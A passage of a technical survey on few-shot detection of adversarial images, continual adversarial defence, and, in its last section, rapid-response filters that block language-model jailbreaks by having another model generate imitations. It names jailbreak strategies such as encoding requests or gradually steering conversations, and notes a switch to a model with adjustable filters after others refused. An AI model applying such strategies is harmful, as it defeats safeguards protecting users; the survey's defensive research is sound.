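*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) presents SimCat, a method that uses an existing network called SimCLR instead of training a detector network. SimCLR was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Its training makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by changing the colours, then makes their embeddings more similar to each other and less similar to those of other photographs.

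SimCat keeps this network frozen. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, a list of 2,048 numbers, SimCat flags the image when

$$w\cdot\varphi(x)+b>0.$$

Training sets only the 2,048 weights in w and the number b, whereas a siamese detector usually has to learn the embedding as well.

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because distances in its embedding match what people notice. They used data from a study in which people saw a clean and an attacked image side by side for two seconds and judged whether the two were the same. Across attack types and strengths, the average distance between the two embeddings correlated at 0.854 with the share of people who saw a difference. Recolouring attacks fitted the pattern less well, probably because SimCLR learns to ignore colour changes.

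SimCat's small number of parameters only partly explains why it needs so few examples. Five clean and five attacked images are only ten points in 2,048 dimensions, and a linear classifier can almost always separate them, even if their labels are random. Moayeri and Feizi therefore also penalise large weights. Under this penalty, the best w is always a weighted sum of the training embeddings, so with ten images, training only has to choose ten coefficients. The problem also has a single best solution, which a standard algorithm finds quickly.

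Comparing each attacked image with its clean version also helps, because both show the same subject. Suppose an attack moves every embedding by a shared shift of length 1, plus an image-specific shift of length 2 in a random direction. In one pair, most of the difference is specific to that image. Averaging over five pairs keeps the shared shift at 1 but reduces the random part to 2/√5, or about 0.9, and averaging over 50 reduces it to about 0.3. Moayeri and Feizi found that unrelated clean images also work in practice.

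The table shows SimCat's detection accuracy for different numbers of examples per attack type. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. Every attacked image comes with its clean original, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attacked examples of each type | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD (ℓ∞) | 77.3% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 94.2% | – |
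| SVHN, PGD (ℓ2) | 63.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 85.7% | – |
| ImageNet, eight attack types together | – | 68.5% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

The paper's abstract reports over 85% accuracy for five SVHN pairs under the ℓ∞ attack, but its detailed results show 82.5%, averaged over ten random draws of the examples. SimCat exceeded 85% with ten pairs. The ImageNet detector had to recognise eight attack types at once, so five examples of each means 40 attacked images and 40 clean ones.

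The choice of encoder clearly affected the results. Moayeri and Feizi fitted the same kind of classifier to a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. With five examples per attack type, it scored 68.6% on SVHN under the ℓ∞ attack and 62.1% on ImageNet.

### How much the new examples add

Moayeri and Feizi also tested SimCat on attacks absent from its training. When the detector was trained on five examples of each of seven attack types, its average accuracy on the eighth was 66.5%. Adding five examples of the eighth type raised the average by only about two percentage points, to the 68.5% in the table, perhaps because one set of weights has to detect all eight attacks. A detector for the new attack alone might gain more from the same examples.

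The detector's average accuracy was 66.5%, but it scored only 51.5% on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is hardly better than guessing. Raising the number of examples from 35 to 140, all from the other seven attacks, left that score at 51.1%. The same increase raised accuracy on an unseen attack based on perceived similarity from 73.4% to 80.1%.

With 100 examples of a single attack type, SimCat averaged 64.7% on the other types, slightly less than with 35 examples spread over seven types. A detector trained only on JPEG-based attacks scored 50.2%. When a defender can use only a few examples, the variety of attack types seems to matter more than the number of examples.

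SimCat can also identify which of the eight attacks produced an image, though not very reliably. It was right 27.1% of the time with five examples of each type and 58.1% with 100, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Knowing the type could help a defender choose a more specialised defence.

Moayeri and Feizi used the same approach against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered images in the training set so that the model misclassifies a chosen image. They screened the training data with two detectors, each trained on ten examples of one poisoning method. One method's success rate fell from 82% to 41.3%, and the other's from 24% to 4%. Three further methods rarely succeeded even without the defence, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it works against unfamiliar poisons.

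### Attacking SimCat and retraining it

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows both the classifier and the detector. Starting from an image x̂ that is already adversarial, the attacker looks for a further change δ that makes both of them wrong:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le2}\;L\big(f(\hat x+\delta),\,y\big)+L\big(d(\hat x+\delta),\,1\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label of the image, d is SimCat, and 1 is the detector's label for an attack. SimCat had 25 examples of each ImageNet attack type, and it still caught 39.25% of the attacked images. (The caption to these results describes the figure as the share that escaped, but the text treats higher figures as better.)

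Adversarial training improved this considerably. In each round, Moayeri and Feizi ran the adaptive attack on the training examples, added the results to the data and fitted SimCat again. They also added altered copies of the clean images to keep the data balanced, and blended the new weights with the old ones. After 20 rounds, SimCat detected 71.70% of the attacked images, and its ordinary detection accuracy barely changed, from 73.21% to 73.55%. The procedure took about fifteen minutes.

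Blending the old and new weights was essential. When each round replaced the old weights completely, the detector ended up less robust than one without adversarial training, probably because it kept adjusting to the latest evasions. The final test used projected gradient descent, the same method that had produced the extra training examples, so it doesn't show how SimCat would handle an adaptive attacker who used another method, such as warping.

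### Getting more from a few examples

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples* that detectors often need too much training data and have trouble with unknown attacks and high-resolution datasets such as ImageNet. *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning* describes a way to produce more training data. The method estimates the distribution of the noise in a few real adversarial examples, then draws new noise from it to create as many "pseudoadversarial" examples as the detector needs. If the real examples don't represent the attack well, the artificial ones won't either.

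### Detectors built on CLIP

Many detectors from 2025 and 2026 use CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. They need less training because CLIP has already learned from a very large number of images, but few address learning from only one to five attacked examples.

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) fit the detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* without any attacked images. CLIP scores how closely a picture matches each of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They find the weighted combination of the ten scores that varies most across 200 clean images and use it as the suspicion score.

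Krakover and colleagues did use attacked images in the design, however. They chose the phrases by hand according to how well they worked on validation data, and used attacked images to compare ways of combining the scores. The wording matters a great deal, since "A noisy image" was almost useless for telling attacked images from clean ones.

The results below are AUC scores, for which guessing gives 50%. Each row shows results for attacks on a different classifier.

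| Classifier under attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Square | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

This detector handles the noisy attacks so well without fitting any examples that a single example could hardly improve it. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool are harder to detect because their changes tend to follow the edges of objects, while those of the other attacks look more like random noise. SimCat also failed on Carlini and Wagner's attack without examples of that attack, and MetaAdvDet probably did poorly on DeepFool with one example. These two attacks would therefore test few-shot detection much better than another variant of the fast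 gradient sign method.

The CLIP detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, which transferred well between attacks, was trained on 1,000 attacked faces for each attack type. It adds a small trainable network to CLIP's image side and adjusts the text prompts, with about 590,000 trainable parameters in total. A version that adjusted only the prompts had about 12,000 and still reached at least 99.4% accuracy on each of the eight attacks. With so few parameters, this version might learn from far fewer examples, but the paper's tests all use the larger training sets.

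*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the matches in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the matches change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to detect attacked pictures. The network trains on attacked images from 70% of each dataset, which is far more than one to five examples.

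After training only on projected gradient descent, this detector had AUC scores between 90.1% and 99.8% on four other attacks. One was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that continues until the wrong answer leads by a set margin. It therefore makes larger changes than it needs to fool the classifier, and larger changes may be easier to detect.

A detector with a high AUC score can still raise many false alarms. In one test on projected gradient descent, the detector caught 92.85% of attacked images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 pictures uploaded to a website were adversarial, this detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 500 clean pictures.

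Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks designed to evade their detector. Across three attack methods, its AUC averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another collection of photographs. The best of four older measures based on distance or density in the embedding averaged 69.3% and 75.2%. Neither Krakover and colleagues nor the paper on attacked faces reports such a test. Both detectors rely on CLIP, whose parameters are public, so an attacker could follow the gradient of the suspicion score directly.

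Different attacks also seem to leave a common trace in language models that accept pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examines such models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Many of the features that respond to attacked images were the same across three datasets and across different attacks. The overlap was almost complete for two attacks with similar designs. The paper's detector can still fail when the number of active features shifts between datasets, because a threshold set on one may then be too high for another.

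### When the classifier changes

A defender may also need to adapt a detector when the classifier changes, even if the attacks do not. This especially affects detectors that use the classifier's internal activity. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of such a detector that compares activity in different layers, and trains a small adapter to convert the new classifier's activity into the form the old detector takes as input. It generates fresh attacks on the new classifier for this training.

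On average, the transferred detector beat one trained from scratch with 5% or more of the training data, but did worse with 1%, where its AUC was 76.4% compared with 78.9%. The result varied a lot between datasets. On the house numbers, the transferred detector did better even with 1% of the data, at 90.3% compared with 77.1%. On STL-10, where 1% is only about 90 images, it reached 56.4% and the one trained from scratch 72.7%. Previous training can therefore be a handicap when there are too few examples to connect it to the new classifier. SimCat and the CLIP detectors avoid this problem because they use their own encoder instead of the classifier's internal activity.

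## Can a classifier be repaired a few examples at a time as new attacks appear?

Unlike a detector, a classifier has to give an attacked image its correct label. When attacks arrive one after another, the defender updates the classifier with a few correctly labelled attacked images of each new type. After each update, the classifier has to handle clean images and every attack so far.

### How one repair can undo another

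Training a classifier on a new attack alone can greatly weaken its defence against an earlier one. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on projected gradient descent (PGD) and then continued training on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alone. The network ended up with 60.2% accuracy against FGSM but only 17.1% against PGD. A network trained on both attacks together scored 42.6% against PGD.

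Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The second round of training measured errors only on the new attack, so nothing prevented it from changing the weights that made the network resistant to PGD. This happened even though the two attacks were fairly similar. With the same budget, PGD could reach every image that the fast gradient sign method produces. Forgetting was worse when the harder attack came first, perhaps because the network overfits to the easier one.

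Updating a classifier on only a few new examples risks overfitting, even if the classifier forgets nothing it learned before. A network with millions of weights can fit 100 images perfectly and still learn little about the attack.

### New outputs for each attack

*Continual Adversarial Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, updates a classifier attack by attack and limits both problems by changing very little of the network. Its first stage uses the whole training set rather than a few examples. Wang and colleagues attack every training image with PGD, which gives 50,000 attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet-100. They train a second network, the defence model, to classify these images, and keep the original classifier for clean ones.

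They then freeze the part of the defence model that produces the embedding. Later examples affect only the final layer, which turns an embedding into class scores. For each new attack, that layer gains a complete new set of outputs. If there are N kinds of object, an image of class y altered by attack number i gets the label

$$y^{i}=y+N\times i.$$

To classify an image, the system takes the number of the highest-scoring output and keeps the remainder after dividing by N.

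On CIFAR-10, N is 10 and dogs are class 5. A dog altered by the third new attack gets the label 5 + 10 × 3 = 35, and the layer has 40 outputs, numbered 0 to 39. If output 35 scores highest for a new image, the remainder after dividing by 10 is 5, and the system labels the image a dog. If the system confuses the third attack with the first, output 15 scores highest and the label is still "dog". Output 38 corresponds to the right attack but would give the wrong label, because class 8 is ships.

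The scheme lets dogs altered by different attacks occupy different parts of the embedding. When Zhou and Hua plotted the embeddings of their forgetful network, the two attacks had produced separate clusters for the same class. But the number of outputs grows quickly. Eight new attacks bring it to 90 on CIFAR-10 and 900 on ImageNet-100, and would bring it to 9,000 on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too many outputs can reduce accuracy. To limit the growth, they discard any new example that the system already classifies correctly. If it already classifies 80% of a new attack's images correctly, only about two of every ten examples per class are left to learn from.

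### Leaving room for later attacks

A frozen embedding may have no space for the new classes, so Wang and colleagues reserve space during the first stage by adding one artificial class for each object class under each future attack. The defender therefore has to guess the number of attacks in advance. For eight attacks, CIFAR-10's ten object classes require 80 artificial ones.

No images exist yet for these artificial classes, so training creates substitutes for them. For example, the network partly processes attacked images of a cat and a truck, blends the two intermediate results, and finishes processing the blend. Training pushes the blend's embedding away from the real classes and towards an artificial one. This packs the real classes more tightly and leaves room between them for examples of later attacks.

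To prevent forgetting, the defender stores a prototype, or average embedding, for each class under each attack. When a new attack arrives, the final layer trains on the new images and the stored prototypes together, so it still has to classify the old attacks correctly. The embedding must stay frozen, because the stored prototypes would become outdated if it changed. Each attack on CIFAR-10 adds only about 25 kilobytes of storage, enough for ten prototypes of 640 numbers each.

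Wang and colleagues tested both parts on a sequence of four attacks: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, EAD and OnePixel. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was 85.3% with both parts, 71.8% without the reserved space and 78.5% without the prototypes.

### Choosing between two networks

The last component is a small network that estimates whether an image is clean or attacked and weights the two classifiers accordingly. Suppose the original classifier gives an attacked image of a cat a dog score of 8 and a cat score of 2, while the defence model gives it a dog score of 1 and a cat score of 5. With a weight of 0.1 on the original classifier and 0.9 on the defence model, the combined scores are 1.7 for dog and 4.7 for cat, so the system correctly labels the image a cat. With the weights reversed, the scores are 7.3 for dog and 2.3 for cat, so the system labels it a dog.

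This small network is in effect a detector. Without it, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images falls from 95.8% to 55.9%, because the defence model has learned to classify attacked images. Wang and colleagues train the detector on clean images and on copies with random patterns of noise, either in single pixels or in blocks, so they need no examples of any attack and don't update it when a new one arrives.

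### Accuracy as the attacks diversify

On ImageNet-100, the defender received ten attacked images per class for each of eight new attacks. Accuracy after each adaptation was between 81.9% and 83.7%, while the best of the other defences tested scored about 69% to 77%, depending on the attack. Accuracy on clean images was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the original classifier.

However, all eight attacks were similar to PGD. They use the same ℓ∞ norm and gradient-sign step, with additions such as momentum or random resizing. *Continual Adversarial Defense* also tests a version without limits on examples or memory, which uses up to 1,000 images per class and trains a separate network for each attack. It did about equally well, scoring between 81.4% and 84.3%, so using up to a hundred times as many examples brought almost no benefit for attacks this similar.

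A second sequence on CIFAR-10 was more varied. The table shows average accuracy over all attacks up to each stage. FACT is an existing method for adding ordinary new classes from a few examples, and the idea of reserving space comes from it.

| Newest attack | FACT, 10 per class | *Continual Adversarial Defense*, 10 per class | Unlimited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (ℓ∞), full training | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
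| SNIM (ℓ∞) | 87.2% | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| VNIM (ℓ∞) | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner (ℓ2) | 81.5% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 80.9% | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| EAD (ℓ1) | 78.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% |
| EADEN (ℓ1) | 78.4% | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| OnePixel (ℓ0) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 96.0% |
| SparseFool (ℓ0) | 74.6% | 78.2% | 95.2% |

With few examples, the average fell by 16 points as the attacks became more varied, while the unlimited version stayed at about 95%. The number of examples explains only part of this gap, because the unlimited version also has a separate network for each attack and so can't forget earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard continual-learning method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, ended at 22.2%.

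Some large losses don't show in the averages. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% over eight attacks to 78.2% when SparseFool was added as the ninth, so either accuracy on SparseFool was only about 41%, or adapting to it made the system worse at the earlier attacks. The original, undefended classifier already scored 29.7% on SparseFool.

The first adaptation also seems to have caused some forgetting. In another CIFAR-10 experiment that began with the same two attacks, the system scored 95.4% on SNIM right after adapting to it. If it did equally well here, an average of 89.1% means its accuracy on PGD fell from 94.5% to about 83%.

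### How much the few examples add

Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples in the four-attack sequence:

| Attacked images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy after four attacks | 83.4% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.5% |

Average accuracy was almost as high with one image per class, or ten images for each attack, as with fifteen per class. This average includes PGD, on which the system had trained fully. If accuracy on PGD stayed at 94.5%, accuracy on the other three attacks averaged about 80% with one example per class and 82% with ten per class.

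The result may be this flat because one example per class is nearly enough, or because the examples hardly matter and most of the performance comes from the first stage. A run with no examples would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Wang and colleagues note that a defence model trained on one attack can partly resist similar ones, so the first full training may account for some of the 80%.

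### An attacker who never sees the repair

All these results assume a grey-box attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. This attacker can train a copy of the original classifier and compute attacks on the copy, but never adjusts an image to fool the defence model or the network that weights the two classifiers.

One experiment shows how much this assumption matters. Wang and colleagues made PGD stronger at each stage, raising the CIFAR-10 budget from 8/255 to 20/255, and accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.4%. They interpret this as insensitivity to attack strength, but the extra strength had little effect because the attacks were still aimed at the old classifier. An attack aimed directly at a classifier should do much more damage with a budget two and a half times as large. Even at 8/255, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored only 73.7% against attacks aimed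 at that network.

The comparison with other defences is also less favourable than it looks. Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on clean inputs to make it resist attackers who know its weights. In a test where no attacker knows the weights, adversarially trained networks still have the lower accuracy but benefit little from that resistance.

Wang and colleagues ran a white-box test, in which attackers could see both networks and computed fresh attacks during adaptation and testing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 51.7% and 55.2%, compared with 34.2% to 36.2% for plain adversarial training. When they built the system on an already robust network, accuracy was 73.4% to 79.6%, only 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than the 71.6% to 78.8% that the robust network scored alone. This test also allowed unlimited examples and retrained the whole embedding, so it doesn't show how well few-shot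 repair would work against a white-box attacker.

### When the defender has the attack's recipe

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two problems that papers on continual defence often treat as one. In the harder problem, adversarial resilience, the defender has only the attacked inputs that reach the deployed model. These come without correct labels or clean originals, and an attacker may have planted some of them to corrupt the update. In the easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, the defender is told the rule for which changes the attack may make, for instance by a published paper or a security team.

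A defender who has the rule can attack any labelled training image and repeat the attack after every update to the network. *Continual Adversarial Defense* falls between the two problems because its defender has correct labels but only a few fixed images, and can't find out how the attack would change after the repair.

Dai and colleagues also define a successful defence as one that keeps clean error low and error on known attacks below a limit δ_k. When a new attack appears, the error may rise to a higher limit δ_u, but the defender has to bring it back below δ_k within a grace period Δt. A service might, for example, set δ_k at 30%, δ_u at 60% and Δt at one day.

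Error can mean the average over attacks or the worst case. In the worst case, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every known attack. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, the average error is 50% but the worst-case error is 100%.

### Limiting how far an attack moves the scores

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, developed a defence for the easier problem. They first train a network against one attack, then fine-tune it whenever a new one appears. In both stages they add a penalty for how far an attack can move the network's output scores. If h(x) is the list of scores for image x and C is the set of permitted changes, the penalty is

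$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

The penalty follows from a bound they proved. Let L₁ and L₂ be a network's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger. Then, with high probability,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\; M\,(S_1+S_2)+D .$$

S₁ and S₂ are the average distances that the first and second attacks can move the scores, measured on a sample of images. M is the most that the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and D allows for sampling error. If M is 1, S₁ is 0.6 and S₂ is 0.2, the losses differ by at most 0.8 plus D. With 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, D is only about 0.014.

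The bound suggests why the penalty could help against both old and new attacks, but it doesn't guarantee it. Before a new attack appears, the defender can measure and reduce only the term for the known attack, so an unfamiliar attack may still change the scores a lot.

Dai and colleagues tested a sequence of attacks on CIFAR-10, starting with ℓ2 attacks and then adding warping, ℓ∞ attacks and recolouring. Each update made ten passes over the training set, or about 500,000 attacked images. On the same dataset, *Continual Adversarial Defense* used at most 100 new images per attack.

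Fine-tuning on warped images alone reduced accuracy against the old ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%, and accuracy against warping reached 54.5%. With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%, and warping accuracy reached 61.5%. The next table shows the results after all four attacks. "Mixed" fine-tuning picks one known attack for each batch and favours those that cause more errors. If two attacks have recent error rates of 30% and 60%, it picks the second two-thirds of the time.

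| Fine-tuning method | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| Mixed | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Mixed, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Most damaging attack for each image | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

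Mixing old attacks into training helps more than adding the penalty. Training on the newest attack alone gave a worst-case accuracy of 2.5%. Adding the penalty raised this to 19.2%, while mixing in the old attacks without the penalty raised it to 29.4%. A defender who has only a few old images can't regenerate the old attacks against the updated network, so can't make full use of them in training.

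Much of the protection against warping came before any adaptation. After the first round of training on ℓ2 attacks, a network with the penalty had 48.2% accuracy against warping, compared with 2.1% for a network without it, although neither had seen a warped image. Fine-tuning then added 13 points to the 48.2%. Accuracy before adaptation depends heavily on the settings, and was only 17.4% in another experiment with half the penalty strength.

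An update with mixed fine-tuning and the penalty took about three hours, and the full sequence of updates took 27 hours, including the initial training. Training from scratch on the most damaging attack for each image took 61 hours and achieved a slightly better worst-case accuracy of 37.4%. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The penalty also has a version that takes less computation because it replaces the attack with random noise. Dai and colleagues found that this version improved robustness to unforeseen attacks when used in initial training, but often reduced worst-case accuracy when used in fine-tuning. The full penalty usually helped during fine-tuning, with gains of up to about eight points across 144 pairs of old and new attacks on Imagenette.

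### Rehearsing without the old attacks

Zhou and Hua considered a defender who can generate the newest attack but no longer has the data from earlier attacks, perhaps for privacy reasons. Their method, pseudo-replay, keeps a copy of the network from before the update and uses its outputs as a record of what it had learned.

The new network trains on the latest attack in the usual way, but it also has to match the old network's outputs on two kinds of altered image. Some are attacked images changed by random noise, rotation, cropping or erasing, which partly destroys the new attack's pattern. Others are blends of two attacked images, each contributing 30% to 70%. Another loss term encourages the new network to give similar outputs for an attacked image and its altered copy. Attacked images of dogs from both attacks then tend to share one cluster, whereas *Continual Adversarial Defense* gives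 each attack its own outputs.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy after both attacks | PGD, then fast gradient sign: old / new | Fast gradient sign, then PGD: old / new |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on each attack in turn | 17.1% / 60.2% | 34.9% / 35.2% |
| Pseudo-replay | 43.0% / 52.3% | 53.4% / 44.1% |
| Training on both attacks together | 42.6% / 49.8% | 49.8% / 42.6% |

Pseudo-replay largely solved forgetting on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better than training on both attacks together. In the first sequence, it lost eight points on the new attack but gained 26 on the old one. On CIFAR-100, the gain on the old attack was much smaller, from 20.9% to 23.4%. The method also needs a full training set of images for each new attack. The two attacks are so closely related that the test shows little about other kinds of attack.

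Wang and colleagues repeated the first sequence with a white-box attacker and no limit on examples. *Continual Adversarial Defense* scored 47.5% on the old attack and 53.9% on the new one, a little better than pseudo-replay on both. Its stored prototypes probably explain the difference, since pseudo-replay's only record of the old attack is the old network.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods also avoid changing most of the network. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, start from a frozen CLIP model and add several small trainable modules, called experts. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that chooses and weights the experts. Another component selects the router based on the image. To train that component without storing old images, the method keeps the mean and spread of each attack's features and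 samples artificial features from these statistics.

After adapting to five attacks on the full ImageNet, the system scored between 67.4% and 69.8% on those attacks and 70.3% on clean images. SSEAT, an earlier method that stores and replays old attacked images, scored between 56.8% and 59.4% on the attacks and 61.0% on clean images. The new system had 58,000 trainable parameters, while SSEAT had 83 million. On five attacks that neither system had trained on, the new system's advantage ranged from less than one point for a JPEG-based attack to 12.5 points for simulated snow.

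The system trains on an attacked version of the training set at every stage, so these results don't come from a few examples. The small gap in accuracy between clean and attacked images is also suspicious. AutoAttack, one of the five attacks, reduced accuracy by less than two points at a budget of 8/255, which suggests that the test images were not made to attack the final system with its routers in place.

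Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, return to the few-shot problem, where each stage provides only a few adversarial examples. One training loss pushes examples away from the boundaries between classes, and another balances learning across attacks. They also replace each class's single stored prototype with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the class as several overlapping clusters. If half of a class's embeddings lie near −1 and half near +1, their average is about 0, where there may be no images, but a mixture can represent both groups. The paper reports better clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

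A mixture can capture only the variety in its examples, so with one image per class it contains no more information than a prototype. Its advantage should therefore grow with the number of examples.

Meta-learning is an alternative to freezing the embedding. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) applies it to classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The classifier trains on practice tasks, as in MetaAdvDet, each with one attack method and one substitute model. Once deployed, it adapts to a new attack from a few samples. These samples can change the features themselves, which a frozen embedding prevents, but a defender who applied the method to a series of attacks would again need a way to prevent forgetting.

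## Can a language model's safeguard block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one?

A defender with ten images from a new attack has little to learn from besides those images and altered copies of them. The defender of a language model can have another language model write more examples, because a jailbreak is text and a capable model can often apply the jailbreak's strategy to a new request. Peng and colleagues' method, rapid response, depends on this.

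### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Rapid response has three steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that has worked on the deployed model.
2. A second language model writes many imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation".
3. The developer uses the imitations, together with ordinary harmless prompts, to update a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers it.

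Because the filter is separate from the main model, the developer can update it quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading language model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Filtering prompts instead of finished answers also lets users read an answer while the model is still writing it.

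To write an imitation, the second model summarises the strategy of the observed jailbreak and then applies it to a new request. The imitations share a strategy but cover many topics, so a filter trained on them can't rely on the topic to detect jailbreaks.

Many of the imitations are faulty. One should have been a request for weapon instructions but was instead a request for instructions to build a household emergency warning device. Such prompts are still labelled as jailbreaks in the training data, which could teach the filter to block harmless requests.

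The system also needs a model that will write the imitations. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, rebuilt the system with newer models and found that GPT and Claude models refused to write them. They used Google's Gemini models instead, which have adjustable safety filters. Peng and colleagues had used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

### A benchmark with six strategies

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to measure how well rapid response works. It contains six jailbreak strategies, including encoding a request, hiding it inside another task and gradually leading a long conversation towards it. Each strategy has a variant that the defender never sees, such as one that uses a different code or adds another layer of disguise.

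The benchmark uses three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first supplies the jailbreaks the defender sees, the second tests the original strategies, and the third tests the variants. A filter therefore can't succeed by memorising the requests it was trained on.

Peng and colleagues defended three main models: GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model and a small Mistral model. Each had the same filter, Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Another language model judged whether an attack had produced a harmful answer. They measured wrongful refusals on WildChat, a collection of real messages from ChatGPT users.

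They compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and their imitations:

- Fine-tuned filter: Llama Guard trains further on the jailbreaks, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. For most of the main models, this makes about 12,000 prompts. Training goes through them once and changes only a small set of added weights.
- Retrieved examples: the filter's weights stay the same. For each new prompt, the system finds the five most similar jailbreaks or imitations in its collection and puts them into the filter's own prompt as examples.
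- Classifier on embeddings: a small existing network turns each prompt into an embedding, and a linear classifier separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, much as SimCat does for images.
- Text patterns: a language model writes a search pattern for each jailbreak and imitation. It has up to five attempts to find one that matches the jailbreak but none of a set of harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches at least one pattern.
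- Protective suffix: a language model writes a short reminder of the main model's principles, which should make it refuse a given jailbreak but still answer a similar harmless prompt. The system adds a suitable reminder to each new prompt, based on its similarity to known jailbreaks.

### What one example per strategy achieved

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned filter worked best. After one observed jailbreak from each strategy, it reduced the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer (the attack success rate) by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the variants.

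The factor of 240 is less precise than it looks. With six strategies, 100 requests and three main models, there were at most 1,800 attempts. Even if all of them had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave only seven or eight successes, and a few more would change the factor a lot. The result mainly shows that the filter blocked almost every attack that used a known strategy.

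The variants were harder to block. The average success rate over both tests was about 1.3%, and the original strategies contributed very little to it, so roughly 2.5% of the variants must still have succeeded. Before the update, about 40% of them would have. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that 2.5% rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

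Text patterns also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on the original strategies from one example each, but they and the classifier on embeddings lost the most effectiveness on variants. A pattern matches particular wording, so it may miss a prompt that expresses the same strategy differently. Retrieved examples lost less effectiveness. The protective suffix sometimes worked better on variants than on the original attacks, perhaps because a general reminder can help even when the wording is unfamiliar.

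All five methods increased wrongful refusals on WildChat, by amounts that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The fine-tuned filter increased them the least. Its developers had adjusted its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Llama Guard had probably not been trained on WildChat before. The filter may therefore have become better at recognising WildChat messages in particular, which would hide an increase in refusals on other kinds of harmless prompt.

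Adding more text patterns could cause more wrongful refusals. If each of 6,000 patterns matched one harmless prompt in 100,000, together they could block up to 6% of harmless prompts.

### How much the imitations contribute

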